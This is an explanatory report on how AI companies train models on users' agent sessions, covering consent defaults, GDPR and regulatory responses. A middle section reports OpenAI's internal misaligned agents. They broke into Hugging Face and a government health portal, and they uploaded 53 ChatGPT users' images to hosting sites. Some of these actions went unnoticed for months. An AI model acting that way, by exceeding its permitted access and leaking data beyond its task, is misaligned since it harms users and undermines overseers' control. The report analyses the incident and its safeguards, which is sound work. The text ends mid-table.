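Both companies have separate rules for business customers. Anthropic does not train generative models on the code or prompts of customers who use its Team and Enterprise plans, or who pay per use through its programming interface (API), unless they choose to provide the data. An organization's administrator can do so by joining Anthropic's Development Partner Program. GitHub exempts Copilot Business and Enterprise customers from training, as well as students and teachers, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model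 training policy*.

There are good reasons to treat business and individual plans differently. A business often has a duty to keep its customers' information confidential, and an employee usually has no right to give away the employer's code. Businesses also have lawyers who read the terms, and they can take large contracts elsewhere. As a result, the models learn mainly from people who use a free plan or pay for their own: freelancers, hobbyists, founders of small firms, and employees who use a personal account at work.

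Suppose 1,000 programmers use an agent, 600 through employer plans that are exempt from training and 400 through personal plans. If a fifth of the personal users opt out, the company can learn from 320 people. If the other 80 opted back in, it would have more data, but still none from the 600. The exemption may therefore affect what the model learns about large, old systems with many authors and strict review more than the opt-out rate does.

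GitHub fills some of this gap with sessions from Microsoft, but its models then learn corporate programming largely from one company. Anthropic can fill it with sessions from partners who volunteer. Either company could check whether the gap does harm by comparing how often business and personal users keep the code a new model writes. If that rate rose much more for personal users, the missing data would be a likely explanation.

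The split also affects fairness, because business customers benefit from models improved by other people's sessions but contribute little themselves. Neither company exempts individuals just for buying an expensive plan, which weakens the defense that businesses are exempt because they pay more.

Company code can also become eligible for training by accident. GitHub excludes sessions from business accounts and sessions in projects that belong to an enterprise. Anthropic's published rule depends on the account, so if an employee works on company code from a personal Max plan with training on, the session is eligible. Some employers have responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids the use of personal Copilot plans on institutional code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

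GitLab, by contrast, leaves the collection of full session data off by default for everyone. To turn it on for a group of projects, the group's owner has to tick a box on a settings page. GitLab then uses the data only to improve and debug its service. It also forbids its model suppliers from training on customers' data. Since GitLab has no generative models of its own to train, it loses much less by requiring opt-in than Anthropic or GitHub would.

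GitLab's rule also gives the choice to an owner rather than to each programmer. Once the owner ticks the box, GitLab logs AI interactions from every project in the group, including sessions already under way. The owner may therefore decide in the afternoon to share something a programmer typed that morning.

### Vincent's criticism

In *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (January 2026), Nicholas Vincent, who writes about the bargaining power of people whose data train AI, argued that coding agents gave users less control than the same companies' chatbots. He found that a Claude Code user could allow training on every session or on none, and could not see which transcripts Anthropic held. As far as he could tell, no major coding agent let consumers delete a single transcript from the company's servers. Anyone who had exposed a secret in a session could only delete the whole account, or turn training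 off and wait for the retention period to end.

In his example, a person opens Claude Code in the Documents folder and asks for a note-taking app. The agent reads the notes to see how they are organized, and one of them contains a medical record. The person approved the session, and perhaps even approved reading the folder, but never considered whether that file should be used to train a model. Chatbot users mostly choose what to paste in, whereas a coding agent decides which files to open in the folder its user chose.

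Vincent attributed this to the speed of development rather than bad intentions. He was enthusiastic about the tools but still advised nearly everyone to opt out. He also suggested, without direct evidence, that cheap subscriptions might be part of an exchange for data.

Anthropic has addressed part of the criticism. By May 2026, its *Data usage* page said that users could delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's computers. The page described no equivalent for sessions on a user's own machine. Those users can delete the local transcript or shorten the default 30 days it is kept, but this may not remove Anthropic's copy. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to erase deleted conversations from its storage systems within 30 days. That page covers consumer accounts that use Claude Code, but it describes deletion in terms of chats.

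Anthropic's exclusion for connected services does not mention files that Claude Code opens directly from a disk, such as those in a Documents folder. The same medical record might therefore be excluded if it came from Google Drive but included if it came from the user's own computer.

GitHub has a tool for almost exactly this problem, but the people who most need it can't use it. Administrators can list files that Copilot must not use as context, and since September 2026 these exclusions have also applied in Copilot's app and command-line agent. According to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), the tool is available to Business and Enterprise customers, whose sessions GitHub already leaves out of training.

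Anthropic sometimes asks for consent to use a single session. After asking how a session is going, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the program removes text that matches known access key patterns and uploads the rest, including source code, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. If the user declines, the program uploads nothing. Anthropic uses these transcripts to improve Claude Code and has ruled out training models on them. Users can therefore consent to this more limited use session by session, but a single setting controls training.

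### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned companies about changing their terms to train AI. The FTC wrote that adopting looser data practices and telling people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms might be unfair or deceptive. It noted that it had brought such a case nearly two decades earlier, against the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading products.

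Anthropic and GitHub would probably pass this test. Both announced their changes publicly and applied them to later use, though Anthropic's resumed sessions are a partial exception. The warning is about how a company changes its promises, and it barely covers which choice a company may preselect for the user. Cursor's July 2026 edits to its data page, which dropped a written exemption for older accounts, are closer to what the FTC described.

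Enforcement since then has been limited. The FTC removed at least three posts about AI written under its former chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Proskauer's *FTC Focus*, a law firm's review of the first half of 2026, describes a shift towards individual cases and limited remedies. It calls the agency's reversal in a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, the clearest example of a change in direction.

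The FTC still acts against companies that break their privacy promises. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had given an unrelated company the photos and locations of millions of users. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company that OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow it to share data with. The settlement prohibits both companies from misrepresenting their privacy policies. This precedent poses little risk to GitHub, whose terms now name affiliates as recipients. It may pose more risk to Cursor, which had promised never to share data for third-party training.

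In May 2026 X, Elon Musk's social network, asked the FTC to end a 2022 privacy order at the close of the year, sixteen years early. The company, then called Twitter, had used phone numbers and e-mail addresses given for account security to target advertising, and the case led to a $150 million penalty. According to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), X argues, among other things, that lifting the order is critical to American leadership in AI. The FTC's decision will give some idea of how much weight it attaches to AI companies' need for data. Posts on X and conversations with Grok help to train Grok by default in the United States. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argues in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a change of name should not release a company from its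 obligations.

### Opt-out, opt-in and consent for each session

The case for an opt-out rule is that it lets a company learn from ordinary users as well as enthusiasts, because most people never change a setting. But for the same reason, it is hard to infer that users who leave the setting on have agreed to it.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein measured the effect of defaults in an online experiment on organ donation, published in 2003. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. When they had to choose and there was no default, 79% agreed. The choice was hypothetical and the cause was popular, so the percentages for coding sessions would likely differ. But the third group's result suggests that a company can sometimes get high participation by asking a plain question.

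Anthropic required users to choose whether to allow training on their sessions, but it preset the switch to "yes". If it had left the switch blank for a random group, it could have estimated how many "yes" answers came from the design of the pop-up. Neither company gave an opt-out rate in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether users mostly agree with the defaults or mostly overlook them, and a very low rate would fit either explanation.

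A company as large as GitHub would still have plenty of data for most kinds of training if it had to ask users to opt in. Suppose a quarter of the 13 million weekly agent sessions in the published Copilot sample came from individual accounts. If 5% of those users opted in and used Copilot as much as everyone else, GitHub would still receive about 160,000 sessions a week, nine times as many as the whole SWE-chat collection. An opt-in rule would hurt a small company more, particularly if it wanted to retrain every few hours as Cursor does.

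The more serious cost is in who takes part. Suppose a fifth of users do sensitive work, for example in medicine or finance. If 2% of them opt in, compared with 10% of everyone else, they supply about 5% of the sessions:

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.05.

Under an opt-out rule, if 70% of them and 90% of the others stay in, their share is about 16%. The opt-in model would be trained on much less of their kind of work and might serve them worse. A company could make up some of the difference by paying testers in those fields, as ByteDance did for computer use. The expense seems reasonable for a company that wants data people are reluctant to give.

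Asking after each session lets users decide once they know what happened, which neither default can offer. The programmer in Vincent's example could say yes to most sessions and no to the one in which the agent opened a medical record. Users in the Copilot sample averaged about four sessions in the week, so the number of prompts need not be overwhelming. Heavy users would see far more, and might soon click through them as they do with cookie banners.

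Long sessions are harder because few people could remember every file an agent opened over three or more hours. The program could list the files and highlight any outside the project. It could also ask only when something was unusual, and otherwise follow the user's earlier choice.

Session-by-session consent would probably introduce a new bias into the data, since people may be more willing to share a success than an embarrassing failure. Failures are valuable in training, as Cursor found when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls. Companies could reduce this bias by asking before users know how the session will end, but then users could not give an informed answer. For most users, the best compromise is probably a general consent question with no preselected answer, plus a button to withhold any single session before training begins.

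### Payment and discounts

Paying users for their data would make the exchange more open. Something similar already happens, though companies seldom describe it as payment. Vincent advised people worried about how Google used their data to avoid its coding tools unless they paid, so free users were in effect giving Google their sessions in exchange for the tools. An explicit discount for sharing data would let people see what they were being offered and decide whether to accept it. The size of the discount would also give outsiders their first good estimate of what a company thinks the data are worth.

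Programmers might be paid little for their sessions. Suppose a programmer has 20 sessions a month, and one in a hundred can become a task for other agents, as in SWE-Together. If a company paid no more than the $1 or so that a machine-made computer-use example costs, the programmer would earn about 20 cents a month. This figure is very rough, because computer use differs from coding and sessions have other uses, such as supplying rewards. But it suggests that most people would get little more than a small discount.

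Payment also creates problems. A flat payment for each session would encourage people to run pointless ones. A discount would matter most to people with little money, who might then be the only ones without privacy. A session may also expose someone other than the person who takes the discount, since a log can include an employer's code or a colleague's messages.

### Bargaining together

Vincent's essay ends with the more ambitious idea that users could pool their session logs and negotiate over them as a group. Coding agents make pooling easy. Claude Code stores its transcripts in plain text on users' computers, so they would not have to ask Anthropic for copies.

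Members of a pool would need to switch to accounts that the company does not train on, for example by paying for API access, because otherwise the company would already have what the group was trying to sell. Software on each member's computer would remove secrets and personal details, and let the member hold back particular sessions. The group could then add information the company lacks, such as whether the code was still in use a month later. Finally, it would offer the collection to AI companies on agreed terms, which could cover price, retention, deletion and the kinds of model the buyer may train.

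The argument for acting together is that one person's refusal has almost no effect. Suppose the benefit of training data grows with the logarithm of the number of contributors:

benefit = log₁₀ N.

With a million contributors, the benefit is 6. The company loses practically nothing if one of them leaves, so it has no reason to negotiate with that person. If 900,000 leave, the benefit falls to 5, a loss of about 17%, which gives the company a strong reason to negotiate. A group could also afford a lawyer to read the terms, while few individuals will hire one for a subscription.

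By the same formula, if a group of 100,000 left, the benefit would fall only from 6 to about 5.95, or less than 1%, and a group that large would be very hard to organize. To have much influence, a group would need either most of the users or sessions that the company could not easily find elsewhere. Specialists in unusual systems might have such sessions. People who work on large corporate projects might too, because the exemptions for business accounts keep their sessions out of training.

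Those people are also the least free to join, because an employee's log contains code that usually belongs to the employer, who may forbid sharing it on any terms. Open-source developers and freelancers who keep the rights to their work have more freedom, but AI companies can already reach many of them through consumer plans.

Redaction is another obstacle. Suppose a session contains 50 identifying items and a filter as good as OpenAI's has a 98% chance of catching each one independently. The chance that it catches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so most such sessions would still contain something identifying. A pool would gather them in one place that an attacker could target. The theft of Cursor's logs from storage it shared with a supplier shows that this is a real danger. Members could review their own sessions before sharing them, but checking a three-hour log is tedious, and the likely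 payment would not cover the time.

AI companies can also get training data from their own staff, paid annotators and machine-generated tasks. Many users will keep the default setting whatever the group decides. A collection that takes a month to assemble and clean would be too old for on-policy training like Cursor's, and would be more useful for building tasks or examples for models to imitate.

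A group might therefore do better to bargain over the terms of service than over the price of data. Businesses already do something similar when they buy software for thousands of employees, and they get exemptions from training that individuals do not. In another concession to businesses, Anthropic softened its retention rules for its Mythos and Fable models in November 2026 so that enterprise customers can keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

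Vincent's simplest proposal would give individuals some of the same advantages. A consumer cooperative would buy API credits for its members, who would then use coding agents under commercial terms. It could start small, because Anthropic's commercial terms already exclude training by default and the group would not have to threaten anyone. The main barrier is cost. Vincent considers subscriptions such a good deal that members would pay noticeably more for the same work through the API.

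## ChatGPT users' images posted online by OpenAI's agents

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The agents were part of the company's internal training and testing systems and were not working for those users. OpenAI had the images because the users had not opted out of training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, describes this as the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

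OpenAI found the leak during a review it began after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a highly capable research model that it used only internally was mainly responsible for the break-in. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that it is unclear whether the images leaked in the same episode.

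### What became public

According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the agents sent training and test data out of OpenAI's systems while using outside online services, and the vast majority of it did not come from users. This suggests the agents uploaded users' images as a step in some task, rather than because the images were private.

The images had unlisted links, which a hosting site leaves off its public pages but anyone with the address can open. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) points out that such a link does not keep an image secure. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) overstates the protection by calling the links "not publicly accessible".

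Guessing such an address is hard, though. If a site uses random codes of seven letters and digits, there are 62⁷, or about 3.5 trillion, possible addresses. Someone who tried a million would have about a 1 in 66,000 chance of finding any of 53 images. A stranger is more likely to see a picture because its link leaks, for example in a message to another service. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images, but some were still online when it disclosed the leak, and removing an image does not delete any copies people have already made.

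Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. OpenAI also did not say exactly where the agents had posted them. Without these facts, outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was. An AI-generated cartoon would probably harm nobody, but a photograph of a medical letter could do lasting damage, especially if it stayed online for months.

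The Brussels Times could not establish whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, some of whom might have uploaded several. The figure also covers only the cases found so far. Seetharaman and colleagues report that some of the agents' problematic actions went unnoticed for months, and that outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents. By early October OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*. If, for example, reviewers had found the 53 cases in the first quarter of the records, and the rest contained them at the same rate, the total would be about 212.

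### What each safeguard did

ChatGPT's training setting, a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", stays on unless users turn it off. The images came from accounts that allowed training, so turning the setting off seems to have protected users.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, OpenAI also excludes data from business, enterprise and API accounts from its training data unless an administrator opts in. This exclusion appears to have worked too, and it would have covered a cooperative like the one Vincent proposed if its members had used OpenAI's models through the API. But it applies only to training data. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told Mills that an agent working for a business could plausibly reveal sensitive information the business had given it access to.

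OpenAI first separates the conversations it does use from the accounts they came from. OpenAI (2025) describes this step and its masking tool, Privacy Filter, in an overview of its privacy measures. Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI also removes metadata, the information attached to a file. If this includes the metadata in photographs, it is a useful protection, because a phone may record the time and coordinates of every picture it takes.

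A version of Privacy Filter then removes names, contact details and account numbers. The public version works on text, and it is unclear whether the internal one also masks writing inside pictures. The filter only changes what the data contain, so it did not stop the agents from sending the images out. It is meant to make a leak less harmful, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well it did so here without knowing what the images showed.

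### Why a picture can still identify someone

A picture can identify its owner even if it doesn't show a face. It may show an envelope, a work badge, a house number or the view from a window. The same picture may also appear on a social media page under the owner's name, where an image search could find it.

Details that reveal little on their own can be enough in combination. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a nurse's uniform with twins, in front of a landmark in a town of 20,000 people. If half the residents are women, a seventh of them are of about her age, one in 50 of those is a nurse and one in 30 has twins, the expected number of matches is

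20,000 × 1/2 × 1/7 × 1/50 × 1/30 ≈ 0.95.

The calculation assumes that these traits are independent, which they won't quite be, but a neighbour would probably recognize her from the description alone.

OpenAI could mask more by blurring faces and any writing. This would barely affect some training but would remove what other training needs, since a model can't learn to read a medicine label if the label is blurred. OpenAI acknowledges this tension when it describes Privacy Filter as a tool that hides personal information while "preserving valuable context". Three people familiar with the company's practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that the data might still contain identifying details and might leak while a model is working.

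### Why OpenAI could not warn the users

OpenAI says that it cannot link the images back to user accounts, so, as Begeek notes, it cannot identify the people affected or warn them directly, though separating the images from accounts also makes it harder for a stranger to trace a picture to its owner. When an attacker copied Cursor's session logs, Cursor was able to warn each affected user, presumably only because something still connected the logs to them.

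A public announcement is a poor substitute for notifying the affected users directly. If 500 million people were eligible and each of the 53 images came from a different person, each user would have less than a 1 in 9 million chance of owning one. Hardly anyone would act on those odds, and the affected users would not know they were affected. Because the images are no longer linked to users, it is probably also hard for OpenAI to find a picture and withdraw it from the training data later.

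OpenAI could keep the link but make it difficult to use by replacing each account name with a random code and giving the table of codes to an outside trustee, who would open it only after a leak. The table would be a target for thieves, and a court could order the trustee to hand it over. Deleting it after a month would reduce the danger, but agents' actions have gone unnoticed for longer. Keeping it for about a year seems more realistic, and whether that is worth the risk depends on how often leaks happen.

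OpenAI might also be able to find the owners without such a table. Unless a user has deleted the original conversation, their chat history should still contain the picture. OpenAI could calculate a *fingerprint* of each leaked image, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of pictures in users' histories. It would then alert only the holder of the matching account.

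The comparison would need a careful second check. Suppose ChatGPT's histories hold 10 billion pictures, and two unrelated pictures have a one in a billion chance of matching. Comparing every picture with 53 fingerprints would produce about

10,000,000,000 × 53 / 1,000,000,000 = 530

false matches, ten times the number of leaked images. Comparing the full pictures in those few hundred cases should remove nearly all of them. Some users would reasonably dislike a search through everyone's pictures, so OpenAI could offer it as a check that people request. No version would reach a person who appears in someone else's photograph.

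People can hear late even when OpenAI knows whom to contact, as it did in an Australian case. Anthony Albanese, the country's prime minister, said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June and that the company discovered this in August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to a general inbox, according to Seetharaman and colleagues.

### What the users had agreed to

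News reports differ on what the users had consented to. The Brussels Times writes that they "had agreed" to training, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's description is safer because the training setting is on by default.

Even users who deliberately left "Improve the model for everyone" switched on had little reason to expect this, because the label states only a purpose and doesn't mention that an agent with internet access might handle their pictures. OpenAI evidently accepts that the permission had limits, since it said of the leak, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

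The case was largely a failure of security rather than consent. A patient who lets a hospital use a scan for research has not agreed to its theft, but a theft would not make the original consent invalid. Similarly, a better consent form probably would not have prevented OpenAI's leak. If OpenAI had used an opt-in rule and trained on the same number of pictures, its agents might well have leaked just as many.

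Under an opt-in rule, a smaller group would have carried the risk. Suppose 100 million users contribute pictures under an opt-out rule and 10 million under an opt-in rule. If 53 images from different people leak in each case, a contributor's chance of being affected rises from about 1 in 1.9 million under opt-out to about 1 in 190,000 under opt-in. Opt-in would still be fairer because contributors would have chosen to take part. But to make leaks rarer, the company has to use fewer pictures or restrict what its agents can do with them.

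The setting could help people who want to decide for themselves by stating that agents may handle uploaded files during training, and whether those agents can reach the internet. But few users could judge how secure such an arrangement is, so disclosure can't replace limits on the agents.

### Collection, training and access by agents

Three risks are involved here, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others. Collecting data creates a risk even if the company never trains on it, because an intruder or a careless employee can expose whatever the company stores. Cursor's stolen logs are an example. Keeping less data for a shorter time reduces this risk.

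Training adds the risk that a model will memorize something and reproduce it for a stranger. OpenAI lists several defences, including removing duplicates, training models not to repeat what they learned, and teaching them to refuse requests for private information. These may work well against memorization, but they do little to stop an agent that has the original file from uploading it.

This leak happened because agents had access to users' images. In ordinary training on examples, the model receives a picture and the computer scores its answer, so nothing requires the picture to leave the system. But in reinforcement learning, an agent may have the picture among its working files, along with tools that can contact other computers. The agent can leak the picture only if it can both open the file and send data out, so a company can prevent this kind of leak by never allowing both in the same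 task.

That rule would make it harder to train agents on useful tasks that need both a picture and a live website, such as identifying a plant and looking up how to care for it. For those tasks, OpenAI could use licensed photographs or pay testers to take new ones, and reserve customers' images for training without an outside connection. *Fara-1.5* took a similar approach with its replica applications. The agents would miss some of the variety in what people upload, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping private pictures off the internet.

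### What has changed since

OpenAI had already made some changes before it disclosed the images. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain".

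OpenAI said in its update on the images that the leaks happened before it introduced its new safeguards. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It has also tested whether data can escape from its systems and added monitoring. These measures address the right risk, but ChatGPT users still had to opt out of training at the end of September.

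OpenAI is examining its agents' past activity month by month, working backward from the Hugging Face incident. This review should reveal more old leaks, but it can't show whether the new safeguards work. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many user files have left its systems since it introduced the safeguards, preferably after an outside check. Two people familiar with the investigation told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was locked down and shaped by company lawyers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged a deeper inquiry.

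The review also depends on the agents' logs, and OpenAI might never have found the images without them. A rule against training on such logs should therefore still let companies keep them for investigations, with strict limits on who can open them.

Alabama had opened an investigation into the agents' break-ins by late August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The leaked images, which OpenAI disclosed a month later, may be a harder case for American regulators. State data breach laws generally apply when a name leaks together with something like a Social Security number, so they may not cover a photograph with no name attached. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a privacy promise, but the images may have leaked even though OpenAI followed every de-identification step it had described.

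## Ireland's limits on training from what agents read

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. The companies had intended to train on what AI agents extracted from e-mail or messaging accounts that users had connected. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the regulator called this "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". It found such training incompatible with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, and secured the companies' commitments not to do it.

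Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish commission leads their supervision under the GDPR. The positions it takes with them usually apply across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), but they don't stop the companies from training on the messages of people elsewhere.

The commission did not name the companies or publish what they promised. It also issued no formal decision, so no court has been able to review its reasoning. Several companies have made commitments on health data and other especially sensitive information, but the commission is still in talks. Its firm limit covers private communications, but agents also read calendars, documents and web pages.

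### What the GDPR requires

A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for everything it does with personal data. AI developers often prefer *legitimate interests*, which requires a company to pass a three-step test. GitHub relies on this basis for Copilot users in Europe.

The company must first have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest, such as making an assistant better at arranging meetings. This requirement is usually easy to meet. The company must then show that the data are necessary because no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Using real e-mails is not necessary if invented ones would train the assistant just as well. Finally, the company must weigh its interest against those of the people in the data, considering how private the material is, what those people could reasonably expect and what harm might follow.

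Safeguards can tip the balance of interests in a company's favour, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The Irish Computer Society's *AI Systems and Legitimate Interests under the GDPR* (2025) excludes data security and collecting no more data than necessary on this basis. An unconditional opt-out does count, because under the ordinary right to object a company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

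The company carries out this test itself. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reports that an Irish commissioner confirmed the regulator can review how AI developers apply it.

*Special category data*, which include information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sex life, have stronger protection. Even a company that passes the legitimate-interests test may not process them without a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, this prohibition covers the whole set.

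That is a serious problem for anyone who trains on e-mail. Suppose one message in 50 mentions somebody's health. An agent that reads six messages has about an 11% chance of reading at least one that does (1 − 0.98⁶), and a training set drawn from thousands of sessions will almost certainly contain many.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. The Irish commission had requested the opinion while examining Meta's plan to train on public posts, and it welcomed the result as a step towards common European rules (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but only case by case. People's expectations depend partly on whether the data were public, their relationship with the company and whether they realized their data were online.

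The board also said that a finished model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase some of the data or, if necessary, the model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission refused the plan to train on private messages altogether, but in two earlier cases it negotiated conditions. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* describes Meta's plan to train on content that adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused in 2024 after the regulator raised concerns, and later went ahead with changes. LinkedIn's plan to train on its members' data followed a similar course, according to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The regulator asked for changes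 and required LinkedIn to report on its safeguards within five months.

### The people who wrote the messages

A user who connects a mailbox can agree to a company's use of their own words, but not on behalf of the people who wrote to them. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as keeping and rereading a friend's letter. That exemption doesn't cover a company that trains a model on the letter, so the company needs its own legal basis.

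Someone who never uses an agent can hardly avoid this kind of training. Suppose 5% of people connect their mailboxes, and a person writes to 50 others. If connections are independent, the chance that at least one recipient has connected is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The agent may never open that person's message, but the person has no way to find out. A company that gets personal data from someone else normally has to inform the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

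The right to object doesn't help much either. People who haven't heard of the agent won't object to it. If someone does object, the company has to search other people's session logs for their messages and for summaries that mention them without a name, such as "your sister". The company could skip any message from a list of objectors' addresses, but then it would have to collect the addresses of people who don't want it to use their data.

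The third party's position is therefore probably the strongest part of the Irish argument. Better consent screens could answer many complaints about how companies ask their users, but the friend who sent the e-mail would still not be asked.

### What the digital omnibus would change

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR as part of its *digital omnibus*, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital law. None of the changes to the rules on training on personal data is in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the final negotiations can start only then.

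The Council's text would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Member states had explicitly opposed this as recently as April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) sums up the October text as more AI training and less data protection.

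The practical effect on private messages is uncertain. KIberblick points out that the balancing step remains, so the Irish commission could still find that training on private messages fails it. But noyb, a campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, was responding to the Commission's original wording. It accepted that legitimate interests can be a proper basis but feared that people would read the new article as a presumption that training is lawful.

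The Council's version of the right to object looks weaker than the Commission's. The industry group EAIF (2026) described the Commission's proposal as including a right to object that companies could not override. The Council's version refers instead to the existing right, which companies can override on compelling grounds.

It would also relax the rules on sensitive data. Companies could train on data containing traces of sensitive information that they had not set out to collect. They would have to delete any they found or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. That would make it easier to train on mailboxes that happen to contain a medical letter, one of the questions the Irish commission has yet to settle.

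According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the new legal basis in their joint opinion of February 2026. If legislators kept it, the regulators wanted clearer rules on the test and the right to object.

### Gmail connected to Gemini

Google's terms for its Gemini assistant show what training through an agent can involve. The Irish commission has not said whether Google was one of the companies it dealt with.

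A Gemini user can connect Gmail so the assistant can look things up in their messages. Google says on its help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* that it does not train generative models directly on the Gmail inbox. It trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from relevant e-mails while answering a request. If an e-mail is short or particularly relevant, Google adds, "the summary may just be the email or file".

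The distinction between an inbox and a summary therefore protects messages Gemini never opens, but may not protect those it opens. The headline of PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* is accurate about the inbox as a whole, and the article quotes the passage about summaries, but a user who read only the headline could easily miss the difference.

Users control training through a setting called Keep activity. If it is on, Google may train on saved activity, including material from connected apps. If it is off, Google does not train on future chats unless users send feedback, but they can't connect Gmail, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users therefore can't have Gemini search their e-mail without also allowing Google to train on the results. They can delete saved activity later, but not chats that human reviewers have already seen, which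 Google keeps for up to three years.

According to its notice, Google relies on legitimate interests as the legal basis for using EU users' Gemini data, including information from connected apps, to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google asks for consent to use voice recordings, so users have to opt in before it trains on their voices. But a friend's e-mail can be included in the Gemini data when a user connects Gmail.

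Google reduces the personal information in these records before training, or applies techniques such as *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Formally, a training method M has this property with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.5, adding one record can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. This guarantee is strong, but it depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one user's session, a message to a group of six people could appear in six sessions. Adding that message could then make an outcome up to e^(6 × 0.5), or about 20, times as likely. Google does not publish its ε or say what it treats as a record, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method protects people who write to several Gemini users.

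The version of Gemini built into Gmail does much the same work under a stricter rule. It does not use people's content to train generative models, according to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. A sender's words therefore stay out of training if the recipient asks for a summary in Gmail, but they may be used if the recipient asks the Gemini app instead, and the sender does not know about either request.

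### One session under five rules

Legislators, regulators and companies could restrict training on agent logs based on at least five criteria: where the data came from, whom the data concern, whether a person approved the agent's action, what skill the training would improve, and what purpose the training serves.

Ana is planning a reunion and asks her agent to sort out the dates. It reads six e-mails. Four are from friends saying when they're free, one is a hotel's price list, and one is from Ruth, who has just had surgery and can't climb stairs. The agent drafts a reply proposing a weekend, and Ana approves it. Then, without asking, the agent books Ruth a ground-floor room, and Ana can't cancel the booking.

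| Rule | Six e-mails | Approved reply | Unasked booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data from private messages | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed once Ruth's details are gone |
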